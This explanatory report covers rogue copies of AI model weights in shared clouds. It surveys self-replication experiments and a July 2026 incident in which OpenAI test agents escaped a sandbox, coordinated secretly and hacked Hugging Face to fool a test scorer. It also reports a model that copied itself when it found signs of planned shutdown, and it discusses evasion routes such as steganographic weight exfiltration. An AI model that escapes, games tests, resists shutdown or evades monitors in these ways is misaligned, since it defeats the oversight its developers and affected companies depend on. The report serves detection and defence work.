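# Stolen AI model weights running among ordinary customers in shared clouds: detection, takedown and the cost of shutdown

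## What does it mean for a stolen AI model to run in a shared cloud?

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over the internet. A company that needs a hundred machines for a week can rent them from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and its programs then run in the provider's buildings alongside those of banks, hospitals, shops and universities. A stolen AI model could run there too, on rented or hijacked machines. Someone might copy an advanced model out of the systems of its developer (the company that trained it), or the model might copy itself out. A running instance that neither the developer nor any authorised operator controls is a *rogue copy*. Finding a rogue copy and stopping it without shutting down other customers' programs is partly a technical problem and partly a legal and economic one.

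### A model is a file

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* defines them as the billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. Training takes a great many processors and a long time. When it ends, the developer saves the weights to disk as ordinary but very large files.

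Running the finished model is called inference. Software splits the user's text into short pieces, called tokens, turns each into a list of numbers, and multiplies those lists by the weights through many layers. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process doesn't change the weights or require the developer's help. Someone who has the files also needs a description of how the layers connect, inference software (good versions are free) and enough graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips that do this arithmetic quickly. The most advanced models need data-centre servers, which is why a thief would want to use a cloud.

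Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model once they have its weights, as people already do with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. CBS News points out that these developers have far less insight into how people use their models. Anthropic, by contrast, could ban accounts that misused its Claude models because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run it like an open-weight model, without the developer being able to monitor its use or ban accounts. The copy keeps whatever caution training put into the weights, but whoever holds the copy can train that caution away.

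Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The developer's service keeps running as before, so the developer may learn of the theft late or never.

Weight theft is easy to confuse with two other kinds of misappropriation, distillation and unauthorised use. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. The new model may resemble the original, but it has its own weights, and the original file never moves. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In a case of unauthorised use, an outside group reportedly reached Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, through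 a contractor's environment. Anthropic had no evidence of a breach of its core systems, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic reportedly 'lost control' of its most dangerous AI model*. If that account is right, the group used the model where it was already running, and Anthropic could stop them by withdrawing access, which would not stop someone running a copy of the weights.

### How a shared cloud works

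A cloud runs on physical hosts, which are computers in racks. Software called a hypervisor divides each host into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system and share of the host's processor and memory. The customers who rent virtual machines are called tenants. Two tenants may have virtual machines on the same host, and the hypervisor keeps each from reading the other's memory.

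A large AI model can fill every GPU in a server, and sometimes several servers, so a tenant running one in a shared cloud will often have those servers to itself. The tenant still shares the building, power supply, network, storage systems and the provider's management software with other customers. A rogue copy would therefore probably look like one more set of rented servers among many.

A cloud's management software is called the control plane. Tenants request machines through it, say four of a certain type, and have no physical access to the hardware. The control plane checks the account's credentials, permissions and quota, finds free hosts, starts the machines and begins metering them for the bill. It also stops and deletes machines. It treats anyone who presents valid credentials as the tenant, which causes much of the trouble with hijacked accounts.

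Hosts are grouped into availability zones. A zone is one data centre, or a few close together, with its own power and cooling. Several zones with fast links between them make up a region, such as Amazon's in Northern Virginia. Tenants spread their systems over more than one zone so that a fire or power failure in one does not take their service down. Anyone trying to stop a rogue copy has to choose which of these units to shut down. Stopping a virtual machine affects one tenant, stopping a host may affect several, and stopping a zone or region affects a very large number of customers who have nothing to do with the copy.

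Providers also differ in what they sell and whether they own the hardware. The large general ones (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud) sell storage, databases and ordinary computing alongside GPUs, and have regions on several continents. Specialist GPU providers such as CoreWeave and Lambda rent out little besides machines for AI work, so a tenant running a large model is their normal customer. A reseller may own no hardware and instead rent out capacity it hires from other companies. The owner of the machines then sees a single tenant, the reseller, and only the reseller has any record of who is really using them. Finding out who holds an account may therefore involve two or three companies.

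### Four events that share the name "rogue AI"

In July 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) described a system that "breaks free of human control and acts on its own to hack another company". This describes two events, but a reader could easily think it also describes a third, the loss of the model itself. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) complains that such phrases make people talk past each other. He sorts rogue activity into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration, and says that the first two had happened by October 2026 while the other two remained hypothetical.

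An agent is a model connected to a program that runs the model's output as commands, returns the results to the model and repeats, perhaps for hours. The commands can run on a different machine from the model. For example, an agent can work on a server in another country while all of the model's computation happens in the developer's data centre.

*Breaking in* means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, whether by technical means or trickery. Human intruders do it every day, and an AI agent can do it without first escaping from anything. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which it deliberately allowed internet access. The agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One tried to get malicious code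 into an open-source project, but the maintainer refused it. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

*Breaking out* means getting past the limits of a test environment, typically a sandbox with no direct route to the internet. *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*, by two Wall Street Journal reporters in Mint, reports that testers had given the models internet access in many of the year's incidents, whereas OpenAI's model hacked its way out in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that the same agents then broke in elsewhere, including customer environments on other AI infrastructure services.

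Neither event moves the weights, so the developer can end both by stopping inference on its own machines. Engineers have done this so far, according to Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of TechCrunch reporting.

*Exfiltration* means that the weights leave the developer's control. A spy on the staff, an outside hacker or, in principle, the model itself could carry it out. A copy can then run on hardware the developer cannot reach, and switching off the original does not stop it.

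The fourth event is an *unauthorised deployment on the developer's own machines*, in which the weights stay where they are but someone or something runs them without approval. According to Albeu's summary, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that unauthorised self-copying may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models.

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* calls both of the last two events rogue deployments. Redwood, which works on methods for keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, defines a rogue deployment as "a deployment of your model where the safety measures are absent". Safety measures here are those the developer applies to every deployment, including internal ones, such as a second, trusted model that reviews the first one's work or barriers against copying the weights. A rogue *external*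 deployment follows exfiltration and runs on hardware that the developer does not control. A rogue *internal* deployment runs inside the developer's data centre. For example, a model doing AI research on a computer that holds its own weights might start a second, unmonitored instance. An employee might do the same for private gain. Hackers who have broken in but cannot get the weights out might run them there and use them remotely.

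A deployment is rogue if safeguards are missing, whatever the motive. An agent that attacks a company while its developer's safeguards are running but fail to detect the attack is not a rogue deployment. An employee who skips a safety step out of laziness has created one, though not a rogue copy, because an authorised person still controls it. Three American agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA, drew a different boundary in voluntary practices published on 16 October 2026. They define a "control incident", in Eurasia Review's paraphrase, as significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. That would cover a model that copied out its own weights but not one that a human spy stole on a disk, although the provider hosting the stolen model would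 face much the same problem.

Redwood Research thinks rogue internal deployments may be harder to prevent than exfiltration, because a simple cap on outgoing data might stop a weights file from being stolen. But internal deployments are easier to end with certainty, because the developer knows where the data centre is and can shut it all down as a last resort. A rogue copy in a shared cloud is harder to end because its location may be unknown, and shutting down the data centre would also stop other customers' work.

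### The paying tenant and the hijacked tenant

A rogue copy can get its machines in two ways, and they leave the defender with different problems.

In the first variant, the copy runs in an account that it, or the person behind it, pays for. Albeu notes that opening an account usually requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. A human thief could pay through a company bank account. The extreme form of this variant is what researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley call a self-sovereign agent. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* describes it as earning revenue, holding its own funds, buying its own computing and replicating, all without human involvement.

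Suppose a stolen model runs on a dozen GPU servers rented by a newly registered firm that passes the provider's checks and pays every invoice. The account has no legitimate user who might dispute the bill or notice anything odd, so the provider has to become suspicious without a complaint, even though the customer resembles many honest start-ups. Once the provider is sure, shutting down the account is comparatively simple. Everything in it is there for the stolen copy, so the provider can stop all the machines and delete all the storage without harming bystanders.

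In the second variant, the copy runs inside a hijacked tenant, a legitimate customer whose account or machines someone else is using. Criminals already do something similar. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group with the incident-response firm Mandiant, describes intruders who break into corporate cloud accounts and run AI models at the victim's expense. Some victims incurred over $100,000 in charges in one day, and some bills reached $1 million before the intruders lost access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Some intruders created extra accounts to keep their access, including one disguised as an internal billing tool.

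When an intruder runs the stolen model in a hijacked customer account, the victim may notice early because it sees the bill, but the takedown is awkward. If the victim is a retailer, the same account also holds its shop, so the provider cannot simply close it. Somebody has to work out, with the retailer's help, which machines, keys and user accounts are the intruder's, and a single overlooked backdoor account lets the intruder return.

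These cases only partly resemble the use of a stolen model. Most of the intruders used stolen keys to send requests to models that were already available as a service, so they never had any weights. Others came closer to the scenario by using the access to host their own agent workloads, as TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports, which is good evidence that hijacked accounts can run substantial unauthorised AI work. The motive would also apply to someone running a stolen model. According to researchers at the security firm Symantec, cited in Markovic (2026), *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, using someone else's access moves the cost to the victim and spares the attacker the risk of an account ban.

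The distinction may be less clear in practice. For example, an account opened with a stolen credit card belongs wholly to the intruder, so the provider can delete it like any other fraudulent account, but the cardholder may complain.

### Whether it has happened

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a rogue copy of an advanced model running in a commercial cloud. Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in October. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, a Romanian account of the research, reports that models have copied themselves from one computer to another under test conditions, but that this is no evidence that such systems are spreading across the internet. The July agents came closest to the hijacked variant in one respect, since they used computing that nobody had given them. They bought none of it, and "somebody else paid for"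 every machine they touched, as ITWeb puts it.

No case has been confirmed, but that does not establish that none has occurred. After the July incident, the newsletter post *…but have the weights left the server?* argued that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy of the model was running on someone else's computer, though its author did not think this likely. The demand is reasonable because copying a file leaves the original untouched, and a developer with complete records of outgoing traffic should be able to provide much of the evidence. The lack of public reports is also better evidence against copies running on hijacked accounts than against copies that pay for their own computing. A company whose account was hijacked would have unexpected charges to raise with its provider, while a copy that paid for its own computing would have no such victim to report it.

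## How close have AI systems come to copying themselves onto other people's computers?

Since 2025, several research groups have got AI systems to copy themselves from one computer to another and start the copy running. These were laboratory tests, using open-weight models and machines the researchers had prepared. In the best-documented real incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had prepared for them, but the models stayed on OpenAI's machines.

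To copy itself, an AI system has to get access to another machine, transfer its weights there and start the inference software. It also has to start the agent program (which researchers call a scaffold or harness), because without it the copy can answer questions but not act. In most of the experiments, someone told the system to do all this, so the results show whether a model can copy itself, not whether it would do so unasked.

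### Copying onto a machine that was already open

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 models ten attempts each to copy themselves, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They supplied a scaffold that let the model type commands and a reachable target machine with basic software installed. They told the model to replicate itself but not how. An attempt counted only if the new model and its agent program both answered queries. Eleven models succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

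The target was a container, an isolated compartment, on a physical server in the laboratory. The model had to log in, but it didn't have to break in or rent anything. Some attempts at harder variants also succeeded. In one variant, a model working on an unrelated task came across signs that humans meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

The Fudan group mainly chose open-weight models. Copying an agent that relies on a closed model moves only the agent's program, which stops working when the developer turns off the servers that run the model.

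*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests the steps of self-copying separately, using 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting weights out, copying onto new machines and keeping access to them. The institute tested seven frontier models, the most capable of their time, and found that none could do every component. They did well at obtaining computing power, for example at navigating a provider's ordering pages, but badly at installing themselves on it and staying there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. Because the institute scored the components separately, the tests did not produce a complete copy of a frontier model. The institute also cautions that a model that passed every component might still fail to put them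 together.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, rated the Fudan study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and *RepliBench* as weak evidence against it. The two conflict less than those ratings suggest. The Fudan study gave its models access that *RepliBench* counts as part of the task, and it tested one short route from start to finish, whereas *RepliBench* tested many separate skills. Both also used models that are now well over a year old.

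### Breaking in first

The first Fudan experiment did not include breaking into a computer. The same group has since studied that step separately in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which treats breaking into computer systems without human help as a core part of any autonomous cyberattack. The paper is about gaining entry, though, and a model that can break into a server has not necessarily copied itself onto it.

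In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether an AI agent could both hack a server and copy itself onto it. They set up web servers, each with one easy planted weakness and no other defences. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find login details and have a second agent copy the whole system across. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that fits on one data-centre GPU, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs. The larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 9 of 47.

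These counts leave out the runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so only about 7% of all its runs produced a copy. That lower rate is fairer for an unmodified model that receives such an instruction, but a thief can train the refusals away, so the higher rate is the relevant one for theft.

Agents using the closed frontier models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's to install. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36, again without refusals. Opus 4 and GPT-5, released less than a year earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36 and 0 of 47. The models have quickly become better at breaking in and installing a model, but the experiment skips the step a developer would worry about most, which is obtaining the closed weights.

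One demonstration came close to this scenario's setting. The researchers rented four virtual machines from three cloud providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one prompt. It broke into the second machine, copied its own weights there and started the copy, which did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. But the researchers had paid for the machines, planted a weakness in each target and arranged for each machine to lead to the next, so the copies never had to search the internet for a victim with a suitable GPU. The study also does not report anyone trying to stop them.

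Moving the model was often harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs, but the second agent located the model files in only 26%. Some agents avoided the transfer by downloading the same weights from Hugging Face, where they are public. A stolen closed model has no such public source, so unless the thief sets up a separate store for the weights, each new copy has to be transferred from an existing one as a very large file.

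### A worm that takes its own GPUs

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the weaknesses those attacks exploit stops them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each target machine. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual hosts that included Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations long.

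The researchers gave the worm considerable help by planting common, real-world weaknesses in the hosts and using a harness that fed the model specific technical information at each stage. The model needed this information because a model small enough for a single GPU knows too little to carry out many attacks unaided. However, by reading published advisories, the worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. The researchers released the preprint while it was still in peer review.

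The 61.8% figure includes machines that never received a copy of the model. Only hosts with a GPU received the weights. The others received the agent program, which sent its queries to a compromised GPU machine elsewhere on the network. A defender would therefore find no stolen weights on most infected machines, and removing one GPU host would not stop the worm if another was still running.

Guan and colleagues used a small open-weight model because a frontier model needs too much hardware to travel inside self-contained malware. Their seven-day runs show that a program can keep itself going on hijacked GPUs without a commercial AI service that could cut it off. Such a program is a small version of the hijacked tenant described earlier. The runs aren't evidence that the worm could last seven days against a security team looking for it, because the researchers chose, for safety reasons, not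 to make it hide its tracks or reduce its network traffic.

### Copying without an instruction

A few experiments test whether a model copies itself without being asked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises one by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy. The researchers asked agents to keep an AI service running on a cluster of machines, then let demand overload it. Some models started far more copies of themselves than they should have, while others, including some highly capable ones, stayed within their limits. Models that reasoned explicitly before acting tended to be more restrained.

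Starting another copy is an ordinary response to an overloaded service, and the agents had the tools to do it because it was part of their job, so the result is poor evidence of any drive to escape. It is better evidence that unapproved copies could accumulate inside a company when an agent has permission to start machines and no firm limit on how many.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company without being told to. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the incident. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies for customers. The set includes 198 exercises that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such exercises looked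 for another way to pass.

The agents got out through a shared internal service from which they could install software. They found that they could leave notes for one another there, and later that a flaw in the service let them reach the internet. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, sent two of its staff and a Redwood researcher to OpenAI for six days to study the episode. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

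On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Over the next three days, agents used these logins and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

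OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to the exercises. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, they attacked a company to pass a test and had no need to copy themselves. METR acknowledges that its evidence is limited because its researchers relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and because OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication.

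The agents' inference ran on OpenAI's systems throughout, and only their commands ran elsewhere. Some ran on Hugging Face's servers and others at Modal, a cloud computing service, inside the container of a customer whose application was open to the internet without a login. The agents first ran code in that container on 9 July and were still using it on 12 July, partly to relay their traffic. Modal has confirmed that the isolation between its customers held. The agents had hijacked a customer's container in a shared cloud, but the customer's machines held none of OpenAI's weights.

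OpenAI reports the theft of credentials, data and code, but does not report that any weights left its systems. This does not prove that none did, but it fits how the episode ended, since OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping its own evaluations.

### How long it took to find the source

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew by then that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after they had first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers and twelve days after they had reached the internet.

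A separate intrusion led OpenAI to the Hugging Face breach. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents had gained administrator control of a cloud cluster. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. Neither had identified the source on its own, even though the attack ran from OpenAI's machines against Hugging Face's.

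OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the same board, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after the shared service failed under the load, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

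By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had stopped every workload using the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 29 July, they shut down one more version from that family, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI needed more than a week to find this last version, even though it owned the weights, knew what it was looking for and could search its own systems freely. A provider looking for an unfamiliar model on its customers' machines would have none of those advantages.

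### Pausing when in doubt

OpenAI has since changed its emergency procedure. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and their actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most serious alerts page people at any hour. If those people cannot prove within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers, and on tools to stop every run of a given type across the company.

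The second half-hour matters more than the first because, under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let an evaluation continue. In June, they traced an alert to its source and let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement in hindsight and METR did not check it. The procedure covers only workloads that OpenAI runs itself, so it could prevent an escape but could not stop a copy that had already left.

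The incident supports part of a wider assessment from earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them highly robust, so they would probably not have survived a determined investigation. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

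### Which steps someone has shown

| Step | Furthest demonstration | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking out of a test and into another company | Real incident, July 2026 | Inference stayed at OpenAI |
| Operating inside a cloud customer's machines without permission | Real incident, July 2026 | No weights on those machines |
| Copying an open-weight model to a reachable machine | Laboratory: Pan and colleagues | Researchers supplied the access |
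| Breaking in, copying the weights and repeating from the copy | Laboratory: Air and colleagues, Guan and colleagues | Planted weaknesses; no concealment from defenders |
| Ordering computing from a provider | Laboratory, as a separate exercise: Black and colleagues | Not joined to the other steps |
| A frontier model taking its own weights from its developer | Not publicly shown | |
| A copy paying its own way or evading a search for long | Not publicly shown | |

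The steps in the last two rows would turn an intrusion into a lasting rogue copy. The October review found no study of sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources, avoiding detection and adding more computing. It covered only the two studies from 2025. The 2026 experiments have since tested breaking in, but not the other obstacles. A human thief could complete the first of the two missing steps in the table by stealing the weights. The model would then need only the skills that open-weight models have already shown in the laboratory, plus enough hardware to run on.

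## What would a rogue copy need from a cloud?

A rogue copy's visibility depends largely on how much hardware it occupies. Developers of closed frontier models don't publish the models' sizes, but open-weight models of known size give a basis for an estimate.

### Memory

Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has 675 billion weights, which take up 675 GB at 8 bits (one byte) each. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* recommends running the 8-bit version on one server with eight H200s. The H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 GB of memory, and the newer B200 has 192 GB (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

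Suppose the stolen model is larger, with 1.05 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1,050 GB. Eight H200s hold 1,128 GB between them, which leaves only 78 GB for working memory. The inference software uses this memory to store intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them, and these take up more space as texts get longer and more conversations run at once. Mistral Large 4, the successor model, accepts up to a million tokens at once, according to Mistral. With 78 GB of working memory, a copy could answer short questions but might struggle with long agent tasks, which are the main reason to worry about a rogue copy.

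Whoever runs the copy can rent more chips or compress the weights. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits, which usually makes the model less accurate. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 525 GB of memory and fits on eight H100s, which are older chips with 80 GB each.

A rogue copy could keep its weights on the server's own disk. AWS (Amazon Web Services) offers up to 30 TB of local disk on a server with eight H200s, and the weights would fill about 3.5% of it. A provider that searched only its separate storage service for very large files could therefore miss them.

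### Rent

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the hourly rent on 28 November at $2.95 for an H100, $6.88 for an H200 and $9.52 for a B200. At that price, renting eight B200s nonstop for a year would cost about $667,000 (8 × $9.52 × 8,760 hours).

| Bits per weight | Chips | Memory left after loading the weights | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 H200 | 78 GB | $482,000 |
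| 8 | 16 H200 | 1,206 GB | $964,000 |
| 8 | 8 B200 | 486 GB | $667,000 |
| 4 | 8 H200 | 603 GB | $482,000 |
| 4 | 8 H100 | 115 GB | $207,000 |

These figures are rough, because EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind its prices and quotes vary widely. *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), by the GPU rental company Jarvislabs, gives $4.59 an hour for an H200, compared with $10.00 to $10.60 at the largest providers. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a B200 at $12.36 an hour before October. AWS raised such prices by about 15% that month, according to *Amazon-Aktie* (2026), a German report for investors. At the higher rate, a year on eight B200s costs about $1 million. Prices also change quickly. H200 rents rose 160% between January and October, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks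 Higher Overnight*.

A criminal group or a small company could afford such sums. A copy that had to earn the money itself could sell text. At the $2.10 per million tokens that Mistral charges for Large 4's output, it would have to sell about 10,000 tokens a second, day and night, to pay for eight B200s. It would need to sell fewer tokens if the work paid better.

When a copy runs in a hijacked account, the victim pays for it. One copy on eight B200s costs only about $1,800 to $2,700 a day, a small fraction of the charges in the worst hijacking cases. For a company that spends $5 million a month on cloud services, that adds between 1% and 2% to the bill. A small firm is likely to notice the extra charge, but a large firm could easily miss it unless somebody checks for GPU servers that nobody ordered.

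### From one copy to ten thousand

Large providers don't publish their GPU counts. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) quotes AWS on single clusters of up to 20,000 H100s or H200s, so AWS's whole fleet must be larger. The table assumes that a small GPU provider has 2,000 chips.

| Copies, at 8 B200s each | Chips | Rent per year | Compared with a 20,000-chip cluster | Compared with a 2,000-chip provider |
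|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $0.67 million | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 800 | $67 million | 4% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | $6.7 billion | 4 times as many | 40 times as many |

A single copy would not stand out among either provider's ordinary customers. A hundred copies would make their operator one of the small provider's main customers, and its staff would probably want to know who the operator was. At a large provider, the operator of a hundred copies might still pass for an AI start-up. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* lists a limit of 64 servers in one advance reservation and 256 across several, so two reservations would be enough for a hundred copies.

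Ten thousand copies would need about 40 customer accounts, each reserving the maximum, and would cost roughly $2.5 billion a quarter at AWS's prices. That is about 6% of the $42.2 billion in revenue that *Amazon-Aktie* reports for AWS in the second quarter of 2026, and too large to pass as a routine order.

AWS could not easily supply the capacity a rogue copy would need. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said its capacity for 2027 is "largely sold out" in an interview quoted in The News International's *Amazon CEO says AWS Cloud capacity sold out through 2027* (2026). AWS holds some back for customers who rent without a long commitment, but even they report trouble getting ordinary servers, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Specialist providers were no easy alternative earlier in the year, when SemiAnalysis' *The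 Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that short-notice GPU capacity had sold out for every type of chip. While the shortage lasts, it limits copies that rent their own machines. It also makes hijacking more attractive, because the victim already has capacity.

The number of agents is hard to estimate from the number of copies, because inference software can serve many conversations at once from one set of weights. One copy could run dozens of agents if it had enough working memory. A defender who finds a single eight-chip server may have found the source of much more activity elsewhere.

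### Moving the file

A file of 1.05 TB contains 8.4 trillion bits. A link that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second moves it in 8,400 seconds, or 2 hours 20 minutes. At 10 Gbit/s, the transfer takes 14 minutes. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each halves both times. These are minimum times, possible only if the thief has the whole link and nothing interrupts the transfer.

Under OpenAI's new emergency procedure, staff have up to an hour to pause a suspicious activity. In that time, a thief with a 1 Gbit/s link would get 43% of the file. A model missing more than half its weights is useless, so a pause would still defeat the theft, provided the thief couldn't resume later. On a 10 Gbit/s link, the transfer would finish 46 minutes before the deadline. The developer needs a control that cuts off large transfers automatically, because people can't respond fast enough.

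Slow detection gives a thief even more time. OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face thefts to its own agents. In that time, a connection of 11 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, could have carried the entire file.

Transfer times would be similar at the provider that later hosts the copy. With a fast connection, a copy could send its weights to another company within a quarter of an hour of arriving. If every copy sent the weights to one new server at 10 Gbit/s, 14 rounds would produce over 16,000 copies in about three and a quarter hours, not counting startup time. Available GPUs would run out long before that, so the chip shortage would limit the spread more than bandwidth.

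### The developer's last chance to notice

The simplest way to stop weights from leaving is to cap outgoing data. If the servers that hold the weights could send out no more than 35 GB a day, the theft would take at least 30 days. But a popular AI service has to send its customers a lot of text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that traffic in and out of an inference provider's data centres often reaches hundreds of gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic by slightly altering the wording of ordinary answers. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

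The defence relies on a model's choice of words being largely repeatable. The software picks each token using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so repeating the calculation with the same model, text and seed should give the same token. The repeat sometimes gives a different token because GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, but in the experiments this left only about 2% of tokens in doubt.

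The developer logs every question, answer and seed. A separate verification server samples answers at random and recalculates the probabilities of all the tokens in each one in a single pass, which takes less computation than generating the answer again. It then scores how likely each token is to be an honest result. A thief who hides data in the answers by substituting unlikely tokens risks discovery. Using only tokens that the server would accept leaves room for very little data, because a choice between two acceptable tokens carries one bit and a position with only one acceptable token carries none.

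The threat model assumes the attacker has complete control of the inference server and an accomplice outside who can send any questions and choose the seeds. It also assumes that the verification server and the log remain secure, that the attacker can't predict which answers the verification server will check, and that the weights have no other route out. It doesn't cover an employee who walks out with a disk or uploads the weights from a laptop.

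Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could have used less than 0.5% of the outgoing information to carry weights, which would make the theft over 200 times slower. A service that sends out 1 TB a day would then leak at most 5 GB of weights a day, and the 1.05 TB file would take at least 210 days. By then, a newer model might have made the stolen one much less valuable.

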